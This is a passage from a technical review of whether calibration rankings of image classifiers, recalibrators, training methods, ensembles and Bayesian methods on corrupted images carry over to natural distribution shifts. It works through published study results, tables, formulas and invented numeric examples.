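The method approximates each score $c_i$, after rescaling, as a weighted sum of factors:

$$c_i \approx \lambda_{i1} f_1 + \lambda_{i2} f_2 + \lambda_{i3} f_3 + \lambda_{i4} f_4.$$

The weights $\lambda$, called loadings, lie between −1 and 1 and show how strongly a score depends on each factor. Wenzel and colleagues followed a standard rule of thumb in keeping four factors, then rotated them to make the loadings easier to interpret.

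| Factor | Scores with large loadings |
|---|---|
| General performance | error and log-likelihood, including their corrupted versions, and error on altered pictures |
| Natural shift | almost all the scores on shifted data, and no others |
| Calibration | ECE |
| Disparity | demographic disparity |

Scores on corrupted images had loadings close to those of scores on clean images, and almost no loading on the natural-shift factor. A good substitute for natural shift would be expected to share that factor. ECE loaded on a separate factor, so it varied largely independently of error across these networks, and ranking them by accuracy would not have given their ranking by calibration.

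The factor analysis is weaker evidence than the rank coefficients because its table pools networks trained on all 36 datasets. The natural-shift factor may therefore partly reflect which datasets have difficult neighbours rather than which networks perform well under shift. The analysis also seems to conflict with the finding that corrupted ECE predicts shifted ECE better than clean ECE does, but the loadings describe the corrupted scores as a group, and the rank coefficients show that ECE is the exception.

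### Why clean ECE can give the wrong order

One explanation for this exception is that a shift usually moves the confidence gap towards overconfidence, whether the gap starts positive or negative. In this invented example, one network starts slightly overconfident and the other underconfident. The corruption raises both gaps by 0.08, and the natural shift raises them by 0.10. ECE here equals the absolute value of the gap.

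| | Network K: gap | K: ECE | Network L: gap | L: ECE | Better calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +0.03 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.05 | K |
| Corrupted | +0.11 | 0.11 | +0.03 | 0.03 | L |
| Naturally shifted | +0.13 | 0.13 | +0.05 | 0.05 | L |

The corruption test gives the right order because it moves the gaps the same way as the natural shift, even though the amounts differ. Let $g_K$ be the positive starting gap of one network and $-u_L$ the negative starting gap of the other, where $u_L$ is larger than $g_K$. If a shift raises both gaps by $d$, the order changes as soon as

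$$g_K + d > |d - u_L|, \quad \text{that is, once} \quad d > \frac{u_L - g_K}{2}.$$

In the example this is a rise of only 0.01, so a mild shift is enough. The newer networks that Hekler and colleagues tested fit this pattern. They were underconfident and worse calibrated on clean photographs but better calibrated under severe shift.

Pinto and colleagues published ECEs for two versions each of Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, and these show a similar reversal on ImageNet-R. The pretrained Swin-B had the highest clean ECE of the four and the lowest on ImageNet-R. The other three kept their order, so Kendall's coefficient for all four networks is 0. Clean ECE can therefore fail to predict the ranking on shifted data even within the ImageNet family, though the cause is uncertain without the signed gaps.

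Networks that start out similar should keep their order more easily. Mukhoti and colleagues tested four Vision Transformers on both corrupted and natural images. By mean ECE on ImageNet-C, the order from best to worst is ViT-L/16, ViT-L/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32. The order is the same on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, so the rank correlation with ImageNet-C is 1 for each. On ImageNetV2 the middle two swap places, with ECEs only 0.002 apart, and the correlation is 0.67. However, ECE on clean images gives the same order as ImageNet-C, so the corruption test added nothing to the ranking of these networks. Four closely related networks are also far too few to establish a general rule.

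### How both studies can be right

The two large studies differ in their models, their tests and what they count as agreement.

| | Minderer and colleagues | Wenzel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 180 published models, from AlexNet to ViT | over 31,000 networks from nine architectures |
| Training data | ImageNet in nearly all cases | 36 smaller datasets |
| Natural shift | three test sets with ImageNet classes | 172 dataset pairs in ten tasks |
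| Main evidence of agreement | the same models stay Pareto-optimal | average rank coefficient |
| Temperature scaling | results with and without | no such step in the protocol |

The range of tasks matters because model rankings carry over unusually well to ImageNet's natural test sets. Wenzel and colleagues found that their pretrained models' performance on shifted versions of ImageNet was almost perfectly correlated with performance on ordinary ImageNet. Results on the smaller tasks varied more. In DomainNet and Office-Home, accuracy on shifted data rose steadily with clean accuracy. In SVIRO and Camelyon17, networks with nearly the same clean accuracy did very differently on shifted data. In Terra Incognita, the networks either failed almost completely at new locations or had no clear order. The appendix shows no task in which better clean accuracy systematically led to worse shifted accuracy,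 but this does not establish that the ranking carries over.

Accuracy can also act as a common cause of a model's ECE on different tests. If ECE under shift rises with the error rate, and the same models are accurate everywhere, their order by ECE will carry over even if clean calibration itself has no effect. This works best when the models differ a lot in accuracy. As an invented illustration, let a model's ECE on shifted images be

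$$\text{ECE}_j = 0.2\,x_j + u_j,$$

where $x_j$ is its error rate and $u_j$ is a deviation of its own, between −0.02 and 0.02. For two models with error rates of 0.30 and 0.80, the first term differs by 0.10, so the deviations cannot change the order. Wenzel and colleagues report average error rates under shift from 0.364 for the best architecture to 0.443 for the worst. With those values the first term differs by only 0.016, and the deviations can easily reverse the order.

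The 180 ImageNet models include some from very different stages of the field's development, and Minderer and colleagues found a strong correlation between accuracy and calibration on shifted images. The fine-tuned networks also differ in their training settings, so their error rates vary more than the architecture averages suggest, but in the factor analysis their ECE was largely independent of error. Someone choosing among several modern networks of similar accuracy is closer to the situation of Wenzel and colleagues, so an ImageNet ranking will probably help less.

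Temperature scaling may account for more of the difference. It moves each model's average confidence close to its clean accuracy, which removes the differences in starting gap that reversed the order of K and L. Minderer and colleagues found that several model families overlapped before scaling and separated clearly afterward. The remaining calibration error was fairly stable. One BiT model had a scaled ECE on clean images of 0.0185 when pretrained on 1.3 million images, 0.0182 on 12.8 million and 0.0185 on 300 million.

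They also note that an unsuitable length of training is a common cause of average over- or underconfidence. Wenzel and colleagues deliberately varied the length of training, so some of the variation in their clean ECEs may come from average confidence, which a single fitted temperature would correct. Recomputing their coefficients after temperature scaling would test this. If clean ECE then predicted shifted ECE much better, the poor transfer would be largely due to gaps between confidence and accuracy that were already present on clean data. If it did not, the networks must differ in how quickly that gap widens under shift, which a clean test cannot measure.

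### Street scenes in other cities and bad weather

The link between accuracy and calibration is weaker in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) tested networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of daytime street scenes from 50 European cities in mostly good weather. The networks were tested under two natural shifts. The IDD test set comes from Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts, and ACDC shows streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The evaluation uses only the 19 Cityscapes classes.

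The comparison covers older ResNet-based networks, three families of transformers and a ConvNeXt. The newer networks handled the shift from Cityscapes to ACDC much better than the ResNets in segmentation error, but not clearly better in calibration. Segmentation error is 100 minus a score for how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. It rose by a factor of about 2 for the newer networks and about 3 for the ResNets, while ECE rose by a factor of about 40 for all of them. The ECE factor is large because the networks are well calibrated on Cityscapes, so the starting value is small.

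de Jorge and colleagues found no clear relationship between segmentation performance and ECE on any of the three datasets. After temperature scaling on Cityscapes, a mild one appeared under shift, but it differed between families. Among the transformers, the better-calibrated networks also segmented the shifted scenes better. Among the ResNets, the better-calibrated networks were generally the ones that lost the most performance. ConvNeXt performed well but had a higher ECE than other networks with similar performance.

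They contrast this with the ImageNet results of Minderer and colleagues, where robustness and calibration improved together. If accuracy keeps the calibration order stable on ImageNet, we cannot rely on it to do so for street scenes. The partial trend after scaling also fits the idea that differences in average confidence hide more regular differences between networks.

One ranking clearly reversed. de Jorge and colleagues measured how well confidence separates correct pixels from wrong ones, which a system needs in order to abstain well. The ResNets did better than the newer networks on Cityscapes but worse on ACDC. A developer who used the European daytime scenes in Cityscapes to choose a network for abstention would have chosen badly for fog and night. The experiment did not test synthetic corruptions, so it cannot show whether simulated fog would have given the right order.

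### Satellite images under simulated cloud

In August 2026, Lehmann and colleagues measured how much the rankings of 16 image models change when the images are corrupted. They left each model's weights unchanged and trained only a final layer on top, in the same way for all 16. They then ranked the models by accuracy and ECE, averaged over four datasets of satellite or aerial images, and ranked them again under simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur.

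| Rankings compared | Kendall's coefficient |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: clean and cloud at severity 3 | 0.39 |
| ECE: clean and cloud at severity 3 | 0.07 |
| ECE: clean and cloud at severity 5 | 0.04 |
| Clean accuracy and ECE under cloud at severity 3 | 0.27 |
| ECE: cloud at severity 3 and at severity 5 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy: clean and sensor noise at severity 3 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy: clean and sensor noise at severity 5 | −0.13 |

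Sixteen models form 120 pairs. Under cloud at severity 3, about 37 pairs changed their order by accuracy and about 56 changed their order by ECE, where chance alone would give 60. The estimates are imprecise. For $n$ models in unrelated orders, Kendall's coefficient has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}},$$

which is 0.19 for 16 models. The accuracy coefficient of 0.39 is about two standard deviations from zero, so there is probably some real agreement. The difference between 0.39 and 0.07 is less certain, and Lehmann and colleagues themselves put more weight on the decline in agreement with severity, which appeared under all three corruptions.

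The contrast between accuracy and ECE also disappeared under sensor noise, because the accuracy ranking was lost too. In segmentation under the same noise, agreement with the clean ranking by ECE fell from about 0.57 at severity 1 to about 0.05 at severity 3, and agreement with the clean ranking by segmentation performance fell almost as far. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that accuracy rankings generally survive corruption and calibration rankings do not.

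The order of models by ECE became fairly stable under heavy cloud, with a coefficient of 0.72 between severities 3 and 5. One would expect this if a strong shift reveals differences that a clean test does not measure. It also fits Wenzel and colleagues' finding that ECE on one kind of shifted data predicts ECE on another better than clean ECE does.

The ranking still depends on the type of corruption. A small Swin Transformer was the best-calibrated model under cloud from severity 2 onwards, with an ECE of 0.09 at severity 3. Its ECE was also 0.09 under motion blur of the same severity, but there it ranked in the middle of the 16 models, well behind a large Vision Transformer at 0.04. An average over several corruptions would have hidden this change in the best-calibrated model.

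Differences between groups of models were more consistent than differences between individual models. Models pretrained on satellite or aerial images had a mean ECE of 0.034 on clean images, compared with 0.038 for general-purpose models. Under corruption the order reversed, and the general-purpose models had the lower mean ECE for all three corruption types at all five severities.

The study tests only simulated shifts. Its coefficients measure how well the ranking of models on clean images holds under simulated corruption, but they cannot show whether the ranking under simulated cloud would hold under real cloud or in a new region. EarthShift, a benchmark of satellite models that uses real changes of place, sensor and date, could provide that comparison, but Lehmann and colleagues note that it reports only accuracy.

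## Whether the ranking of recalibration methods carries over

Much of the evidence for choosing how to recalibrate a trained network comes from corruption suites. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, observe that most recent studies of calibration under shift use only corrupted images. Evaluations of new recalibration methods still rely heavily on such images. In 2026, for example, *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* reported results on CIFAR-100-C, and *TrustMix* reported tests at corruption severity 5.

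Nobody seems to have tested the leading recalibration methods on both image corruptions and natural shifts using the same networks and fitting data. The evidence comes from a large study of natural shifts alone, two smaller studies that tested methods on both kinds of shift, and a medical benchmark that compares familiar data with external data.

### Two recalibrators designed for shift

Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every image, and it loses much of its benefit as corruptions get stronger. Two newer methods give each image its own temperature, which should be higher when the network is more likely to be wrong.

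Energy-based scaling, which Kim and Kwon proposed in 2024, uses only the network's raw scores. For a picture with raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the energy is

$$F = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}.$$

Large raw scores give a low energy, which is typical of pictures that the network classifies correctly. Besides labelled validation pictures, the method needs a small set of pictures that have nothing to do with the task. Kim and Kwon used photographs of textures. Roschewitz and colleagues set out the procedure:

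1. Fit an ordinary temperature $T_0$ on the validation pictures.
2. Compute the energy of every validation picture and every texture picture.
3. Fit one bell curve, $P_1$, to the energies of the correctly classified pictures, and another, $P_2$, to the energies of the misclassified pictures and the textures together.
4. Give each picture the temperature
$$T = T_0 - \theta_1 P_1(F) + \theta_2 P_2(F),$$
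with the $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ that bring the probabilities closest to the labels in squared error. The textures count as having a label of 0 for every class.

An image whose energy is typical of correct predictions gets a lower temperature and so a higher confidence. In this invented example, $T_0$ is 1.5 and both $\theta$s are 3. The mean energy is −8 for correct predictions and −4 for incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 2 for each.

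| Raw scores | Energy | Temperature | Confidence with $T_0$ alone | Confidence with energy-based scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 1 | −8.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 3, 2, 1 | −3.41 | 2.03 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Like temperature scaling, the method leaves accuracy unchanged. It can help under shift if unfamiliar pictures produce small raw scores, but it will make the network more confident in its mistakes if scans from a new hospital produce large raw scores and wrong answers.

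Density-aware calibration, from Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), instead uses the lists of numbers that a network computes for a picture at its different layers. Similar pictures have similar lists. The method measures how far a new picture lies from its nearest neighbours among familiar pictures, at several layers, and uses these distances to adjust the temperature. It can be added to another recalibrator, such as temperature scaling or energy-based scaling, and needs no data from other hospitals or cameras.

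On CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, Kim and Kwon found that energy-based scaling outperformed a wide range of other recalibrators, and they got their best results by combining it with density-aware calibration. Someone choosing from these tests alone would use the two methods together.

### Eight tasks with natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues tested both methods on natural shifts. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks and compared ten recalibrators.

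| Task | Classes | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 | photographs of some subtypes of each class | other subtypes |
| Entity30 | 30 | photographs of some subtypes of each class | other subtypes |
| Camelyon17 | 2 | tissue from three hospitals | tissue from two other hospitals |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
| Retina scans | 5 | scans from the United States | scans from France and India |
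| Mammograms | 4 | one type of scanner | five other scanners and one other image format |
| iWildCam | 182 | known wildlife cameras | new cameras |
| DomainNet | 345 | photographs | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches |

Of the 420 networks, 240 started from random weights, with six architectures and five training methods for each task. The other 180 started from large pretrained models such as CLIP.

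Kim and Kwon's method, energy-based scaling, uses texture pictures during fitting, and most of its competitors do not. Roschewitz and colleagues considered this unfair, so they also fitted three older recalibrators, including temperature scaling, with the same textures. They labelled each texture picture with equal probabilities for all classes, added it to the validation set, and fitted the temperature on the combined data. They also tested energy-based scaling without textures. The number of texture pictures was always about 10% of the number of validation pictures, which gave a good balance between familiar and shifted data for most recalibrators and tasks.

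For networks trained from scratch, the recalibrators fitted with textures were the best calibrated under shift on all eight tasks, by both ECE and Brier score. They differed significantly from the recalibrators fitted without textures, but not from one another. Temperature scaling with textures was at least as good as energy-based scaling and the most consistent across tasks. For networks that started from pretrained models, it had the best average calibration across familiar and shifted data on six of the eight tasks.

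The textures therefore account for most of the advantage, and the more elaborate formula adds little. The textures helped even on medical scans, which look nothing like them.

Density-aware calibration substantially improved calibration on the mammograms but made little difference on Living17, Entity30 and the chest X-rays. On Camelyon17, it made calibration under shift worse when combined with energy-based scaling or with one of the older recalibrators. Its usefulness under corruptions therefore does not reliably predict whether it will help at a particular hospital.

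These results suggest that the ranking reverses, but they don't prove it. Roschewitz and colleagues tested no corrupted images, so comparing their results with Kim and Kwon's means comparing different networks, tasks and fitting data. Kim and Kwon's corruption tests might also have shown no advantage for energy-based scaling if temperature scaling had been fitted on the same textures. The original ranking would then reflect unequal fitting data rather than the type of shift. Fitting temperature scaling with textures and testing it on ImageNet-C would help to separate the two explanations.

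Density-aware calibration is a different case because its effect varied between natural shifts within a single study, so no ranking from a corruption suite could have matched the results on all eight tasks.

### Why unrelated pictures help, and when they hurt

A network should have low confidence on images of textures, since they fit none of its classes. Adding them to the validation set therefore raises the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence on every image. The network becomes underconfident on familiar data, which helps offset overconfidence under distribution shift, as it did for the networks in earlier experiments that started out underconfident.

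Suppose ordinary temperature scaling leaves a confidence gap of zero on familiar pictures, and the textures lower the gap by 0.05 everywhere.

| | Familiar pictures | Mild shift | Strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with ordinary temperature scaling | 0 | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| Gap with textures added | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

The textures improve calibration under the strong shift, but worsen it slightly under the mild one and clearly on familiar pictures. On five of the eight tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues likewise found that methods with better calibration under shift often had worse calibration on familiar data. A recalibrator's rank can therefore depend on the size of the shift. The textures would rank higher in a test at severity 5, but a hospital whose new scanner differs only slightly from the old one might do better without them.

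The trade-off may also explain why the textures stopped helping when Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles by averaging the predictions of three randomly drawn networks. In ensembles, the textures often made calibration under shift worse, such as on the retina scans, the mammograms and Camelyon17, and they did more harm on familiar data. Averaging already lowers confidence. If it has reduced the gap under the strong shift to +0.02, a further reduction of 0.05 from the textures makes the gap −0.03, which is slightly worse.

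For ensembles, the best approach was to fit an ordinary temperature for each network and then average the predictions. On shifted data, this always gave a lower ECE than averaging first and then fitting one temperature. On familiar data, averaging first gave the lower ECE for five of the tasks. The best recalibrator for a single network is therefore not the best one for an ensemble, and a corruption test on single networks would not show this.

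Roschewitz and colleagues also examined training methods meant to improve calibration. Label smoothing replaces the training target of 1 for the true class with a slightly lower number and spreads the remainder over the classes. Entropy regularisation changes the training loss to favour less concentrated probabilities. Without recalibration, networks trained from scratch with both techniques together had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on Living17 and Entity30 their ECE was half that of ordinary networks. Neither technique was as consistent alone. After recalibration, no training method was consistently better than ordinary training. A ranking of training methods based on confidences before recalibration is therefore little help in choosing one for a system that will be recalibrated.

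### Recalibrators fitted on corrupted pictures

Another approach is to corrupt the validation images deliberately, so that the recalibrator is fitted to data with some shift. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2021 that alters the images at random. Roschewitz and colleagues object that such a recalibrator can work only as well as the alterations match the real shift.

*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* tests two related methods on both corrupted and natural images. Both start with six copies of a validation set, one clean and five pixelated at increasing severities. The simpler method, surrogate temperature scaling, fits one temperature on all six copies together. The adaptive method works in three steps:

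1. Fit a separate temperature on each copy.
2. Compute the network's mean confidence on the new, unlabelled pictures.
3. Use the temperature from the copy whose mean confidence is closest.

About 100 new pictures are enough for the second step. The comparison includes two 2020 methods, CPCS and TransCal, that also use unlabelled pictures from the new setting. They weight each validation picture by $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, where $p$ describes how common such a picture is in the familiar data and $q$ how common it is in the new data. They then fit a temperature with these weights.

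The corruption tests used a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10-C and a 50-layer network on ImageNet-C. They excluded pixelation and three corruptions that resembled distortions used in training the networks. On the remaining corruptions, the two methods fitted on pixelated images had the lowest average ECE, and their advantage was largest at high severities. At low severities, the simpler of the two was somewhat worse calibrated than ordinary temperature scaling, but the adaptive one was not.

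The next table gives the ECE on natural test sets, with the rank in brackets. The ImageNetV2 column uses the version that matches the original dataset's level of worker agreement. The Office-Home column averages all 12 shifts between that dataset's four kinds of picture. The VisDA column averages six networks trained on images of computer-generated objects and tested on real photographs.

| Method | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | Office-Home | VisDA |
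|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.088 (5) | 0.223 (4) | 0.140 (5) | 0.228 (4) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.048 (3) | 0.161 (3) | 0.139 (3=) | 0.230 (5) |
| CPCS | 0.053 (4) | 0.388 (5) | 0.139 (3=) | 0.223 (3) |
| TransCal | 0.123 (6) | 0.522 (6) | 0.113 (1) | 0.272 (6) |
| Adaptive, pixelated pictures | 0.044 (1) | 0.107 (1) | 0.143 (6) | 0.172 (2) |
| Simple, pixelated pictures | 0.047 (2) | 0.159 (2) | 0.125 (2) | 0.141 (1) |

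The methods that ranked highest on the corruption test also ranked highest on the two ImageNet sets, although on ImageNetV2 they beat ordinary temperature scaling by only 0.001 to 0.004. On Office-Home, the adaptive method fell to last place and TransCal rose from last to first. The simpler method ranked first or second on all four sets, so its good result on corrupted images carried over better than the adaptive method's.

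The individual Office-Home results suggest why the adaptive method failed. In four of the 12 shifts, including all three that start from art, its ECE exactly matched that of ordinary temperature scaling, which implies that it had chosen the clean copy. When a network trained on art classified clip art, the ECE was 0.281 with either method. The network must have been nearly as confident on the clip art as on familiar pictures, so the adaptive method detected no shift.

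This weakness matters for natural shifts in general. The adaptive method assumes that a given drop in confidence goes with the same drop in accuracy on pixelated and natural images. But in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, confidence dropped much less under a natural shift than under corruptions that reduced accuracy by the same amount. Suppose a new camera lowers accuracy as much as pixelation at severity 4, but lowers confidence only as much as pixelation at severity 2. The method then applies the temperature for severity 2, which leaves the network overconfident. Testing on a corruption suite can't reveal this problem if a given drop in confidence goes with a similar drop in accuracy under every corruption in the suite.

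Unlike the networks in the ImageNet tests, the Office-Home and VisDA networks were also trained on unlabelled pictures from the new setting, to make them more accurate there. Some of the changes in rank may come from this difference in training rather than from the images. The weights that TransCal and CPCS use are hard to estimate when the network represents familiar and new pictures very differently. This may explain their high ECE on sketches, but not why TransCal was also last on VisDA.

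### Training methods tested on both kinds of shift

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Rectification for Robust Calibration under Distribution Shift*, compared seven training methods, with and without temperature scaling, on three corruption suites and three WILDS tasks. Unlike temperature scaling, these methods change the network's weights, but both are used to improve calibration.

Their own method is based on the idea that networks often rely on fine detail, such as leaf texture behind a bird, which a shift easily changes. In each round of training, it removes fine detail from 5% or 10% of the pictures. It divides these pictures into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern so that most of the fine ones disappear.

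Training on blurred detail can make the network underconfident on ordinary pictures. The method therefore computes two gradients, which are lists of numbers that indicate how to change the weights. One, $g_m$, concerns classification on all the pictures, and the other, $g_c$, concerns calibration on the unfiltered ones. If they conflict, meaning that $g_m \cdot g_c < 0$, the method removes the conflicting part:

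$$g = g_m - \frac{g_m \cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c \rVert^2}\, g_c.$$

For example, if $g_m$ is (2, −1) and $g_c$ is (0, 1), the result is (2, 0), which no longer works against calibration.

The other methods are ordinary training, label smoothing, two focal losses (which give less weight to easy pictures), MaxEnt (which keeps predictions close to statistics of the training data) and BSCE-GRA (which weights pictures by the network's uncertainty). The table shows ECE before temperature scaling, with ranks in brackets.

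| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny ImageNet-C | Camelyon17 | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.226 (7) | 0.383 (7) | 0.355 (7) | 0.122 (7) | 0.150 (7) | 0.419 (7) |
| Label smoothing | 0.137 (4) | 0.111 (2) | 0.140 (1) | 0.083 (6) | 0.086 (6) | 0.336 (6) |
| Focal loss (FLSD-53) | 0.147 (6) | 0.206 (6) | 0.171 (3) | 0.063 (5) | 0.078 (5) | 0.287 (4) |
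| Dual focal loss | 0.140 (5) | 0.122 (3) | 0.203 (4) | 0.027 (2) | 0.070 (3) | 0.266 (2) |
| MaxEnt | 0.112 (2) | 0.167 (5) | 0.272 (6) | 0.040 (3) | 0.071 (4) | 0.307 (5) |
| BSCE-GRA | 0.133 (3) | 0.164 (4) | 0.204 (5) | 0.055 (4) | 0.050 (2) | 0.274 (3) |
| Frequency filtering | 0.071 (1) | 0.099 (1) | 0.165 (2) | 0.024 (1) | 0.033 (1) | 0.251 (1) |

The top and bottom of the ranking carried over well. Frequency filtering ranked first on five of the six tests, and ordinary training ranked last on all of them. Label smoothing's rank did not carry over. It ranked between first and fourth on the corruption suites but second-worst, in sixth place, on all three WILDS tasks, so its result on Tiny ImageNet-C did not predict its rank under natural shifts.

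Comparing the rankings from each corruption suite with those from each WILDS task gives nine Kendall coefficients, which range from 0.14 to 0.62 and average 0.43. The three corruption suites agree with one another no better, also averaging 0.43, while each pair of WILDS tasks has a coefficient of 0.81. With so few methods, a single one can change the coefficient a lot. Leaving out label smoothing raises the average agreement between corruptions and WILDS to 0.69.

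The tests differ in more than the kind of shift. The networks for the corruption suites were trained from scratch on small images, while those for WILDS started from ImageNet weights and mostly had other architectures. Zhang and colleagues applied frequency filtering only to the last layer of a normally trained network for the corruption results, but to the whole network for WILDS. Any of these differences might explain label smoothing's fall in rank.

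The new method may also have had an advantage on the corruption suites, because its network trained on damage similar to part of the test. Its filtering follows the steps of JPEG compression, one of the 15 corruption types in the tests. Its three strength settings, 15, 18 and 25, are the quality settings of ImageNet-C's JPEG corruption at the first three severities. This overlap can't explain the method's first place on the WILDS tasks, so those results are better evidence for it.

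Temperature scaling reduces many of the differences between methods. On iWildCam, frequency filtering had an ECE of 0.030 after scaling, compared with 0.036 for ordinary training. On FMoW, BSCE-GRA moved ahead of frequency filtering, with an ECE of 0.036 compared with 0.038. Label smoothing still ranked sixth or seventh on the WILDS tasks, so average confidence alone does not explain its poor rank there.

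The largest reversal in ranking after temperature scaling is probably due to a badly fitted temperature. BSCE-GRA ranked first on FMoW but last on Tiny ImageNet-C, with an ECE of 0.478. Temperature scaling also raised its ECE on clean Tiny ImageNet images from 0.021 to 0.152, which a well-fitted temperature should not do, so the fit was apparently poor even without corruption.

### Medical images from elsewhere

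In *MVC-Bench* (August 2026), Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues asked whether the best-calibrated method on familiar medical images remains the best on external ones. They used CLIP and similar models made for medicine. They adapted a model to a task by adjusting only a small set of numbers that stand in for the wording of the class descriptions.

For each model, they ranked seven methods by ECE on a familiar dataset and again on external ones. The methods included temperature scaling, label smoothing, and adaptation without any calibration step. The 30 comparisons come from eight retina-scan models tested on three external datasets each, two chest X-ray models tested on one each, and two tissue-image models tested on two each.

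| Kendall's coefficient over 30 comparisons | |
|---|---|
| Mean | −0.06 |
| Median | −0.05 |
| Negative | 17 |
| Positive | 13 |
| Significantly positive | 0 |

The absence of significant results means little by itself. When two rankings of seven methods are unrelated, the coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.32, so even moderate agreement would not be significant in a single comparison. The mean coefficient is more informative. If the comparisons were independent, its standard error would be about 0.06, making the mean compatible with no agreement and hard to reconcile with substantial agreement. The real uncertainty is larger because the retina models share the same test sets, so the comparisons aren't independent.

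The result also depends on the calibration measure, and is firmest for ECE. Several CLIP models partly kept their ranking on external retina scans under adaptive calibration error, which uses bins of equal size within each class. Some also did under maximum calibration error, which counts only the error in the worst bin, especially on Messidor-2, a dataset closely related to the training set.

One of the CLIP models shows how large a reversal can be. The first column averages results on four retina datasets, where the training and test scans come from the same dataset. The second averages results on external datasets.

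| Method | ECE, familiar scans | ECE, external scans |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration step | 0.044 | 0.337 |
| ECCV_ZS, which draws on the model's pretraining | 0.265 | 0.158 |
| MCM, the benchmark's own method | 0.034 | 0.201 |

ECCV_ZS had by far the highest ECE of the three on familiar scans and the lowest on external ones. A model that starts out underconfident would show this pattern. MCM, which widens the gap between the true class's score and the other scores during training, had the lowest ECE in 10 of 12 settings on familiar data but in 4 of 12 on external data.

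Sharifdeen and colleagues' benchmark shows that a validation set from one hospital is a poor basis for choosing a calibration method for use at another, at least by ECE. They did not test corrupted images, so the benchmark does not show whether corrupted copies of the same scans would have given a better ranking. They might have, since Wenzel and colleagues found that ECE on corrupted images predicted ECE under natural shift better than ECE on clean images did, but that study compared networks rather than recalibrators.

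## Whether the ranking of ensembles and Bayesian methods carries over

Ensembles and Bayesian methods average the predictions of several networks, or of several versions of one network, whereas temperature scaling and similar methods adjust the confidence of one trained network. Ensembles of image classifiers are among the best calibrated of these methods on corrupted images, and mostly remain so under natural shift. The ranking of the Bayesian methods is much less stable, changing between corrupted and natural images and from one natural test set to another.

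### How the methods average

A Bayesian method treats a network's weights $\theta$ as uncertain. Some settings of the weights explain the training data better than others, and the probability of each setting given the data is called the posterior. The method draws $S$ settings from the posterior and averages their predictions:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s).$$

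Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, so the methods differ in how they obtain the settings $\theta_s$.

- Dropout sampling switches off different random parts of one trained network for each draw.
- Variational inference learns an average value and a spread for each weight during training.
- The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network and puts a bell curve around its weights, which is wide wherever a change in the weights hardly affects the training loss.
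- SWAG saves the weights at many points late in training and fits a bell curve to them.

A deep ensemble fits the same formula, with each $\theta_s$ a separately trained network. The four Bayesian methods mostly stay near one solution, while ensemble members can reach quite different ones. One can also combine the two, for example by averaging several SWAG networks.

### The order on corrupted images

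In their 2019 corruption tests, Ovadia and colleagues found that the methods had similar ECEs at low severities. At higher severities, ensembles did best on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, usually followed by dropout sampling and then temperature scaling. Methods that applied dropout or variational inference only to the last layer often did no better than an ordinary network.

Ensembles lead most clearly in the hard cases. On corrupted CIFAR-10, dropout had a slightly lower median ECE than ensembles but a clearly higher upper quartile. Dropout's rank also depends on the measure. On corrupted ImageNet, its median ECE was less than half that of the ordinary network, but its median Brier score was worse, at 0.754 against 0.733 (not divided by the number of classes). Ensembles had the best median on both measures on corrupted ImageNet.

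A ranking of methods can fail to carry over even from one artificial shift to another. When Ovadia and colleagues rotated MNIST's small images of handwritten digits or moved them sideways, variational inference had the best Brier score by a wide margin, although it was the least accurate method on ordinary digits. It was less confident than the other methods, which helped once many predictions were wrong. It lost this lead on larger problems, and on corrupted CIFAR-10 its median ECE was worse than that of temperature scaling.

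The ensemble's lead in ECE did not extend to their advertising data either. When they scrambled the categories, the median ECE was 0.100 for the ensemble, 0.097 for the ordinary network and 0.085 for dropout, though the ensemble still had the best median Brier score.

### The same methods on corrupted and natural images

Seligmann and colleagues tested largely the same methods on CIFAR-10-C and on tasks from WILDS. The table gives the ECEs from their appendix, with ranks among these six methods in brackets. The FMoW figures cover all regions of the world, and the variational inference method is Bayes by Backprop, a standard version.

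| Method | CIFAR-10-C, severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 | iWildCam | FMoW | RxRx1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.080 (5) | 0.128 (5) | 0.217 (5) | 0.140 (6) | 0.353 (5) | 0.262 (4) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.014 (2) | 0.027 (1) | 0.075 (2) | 0.019 (1) | 0.128 (1) | 0.071 (2) |
| Dropout | 0.011 (1) | 0.047 (3) | 0.141 (3) | 0.138 (5) | 0.349 (4) | 0.288 (5) |
| SWAG | 0.047 (3) | 0.032 (2) | 0.018 (1) | 0.117 (4) | 0.327 (3) | 0.301 (6) |
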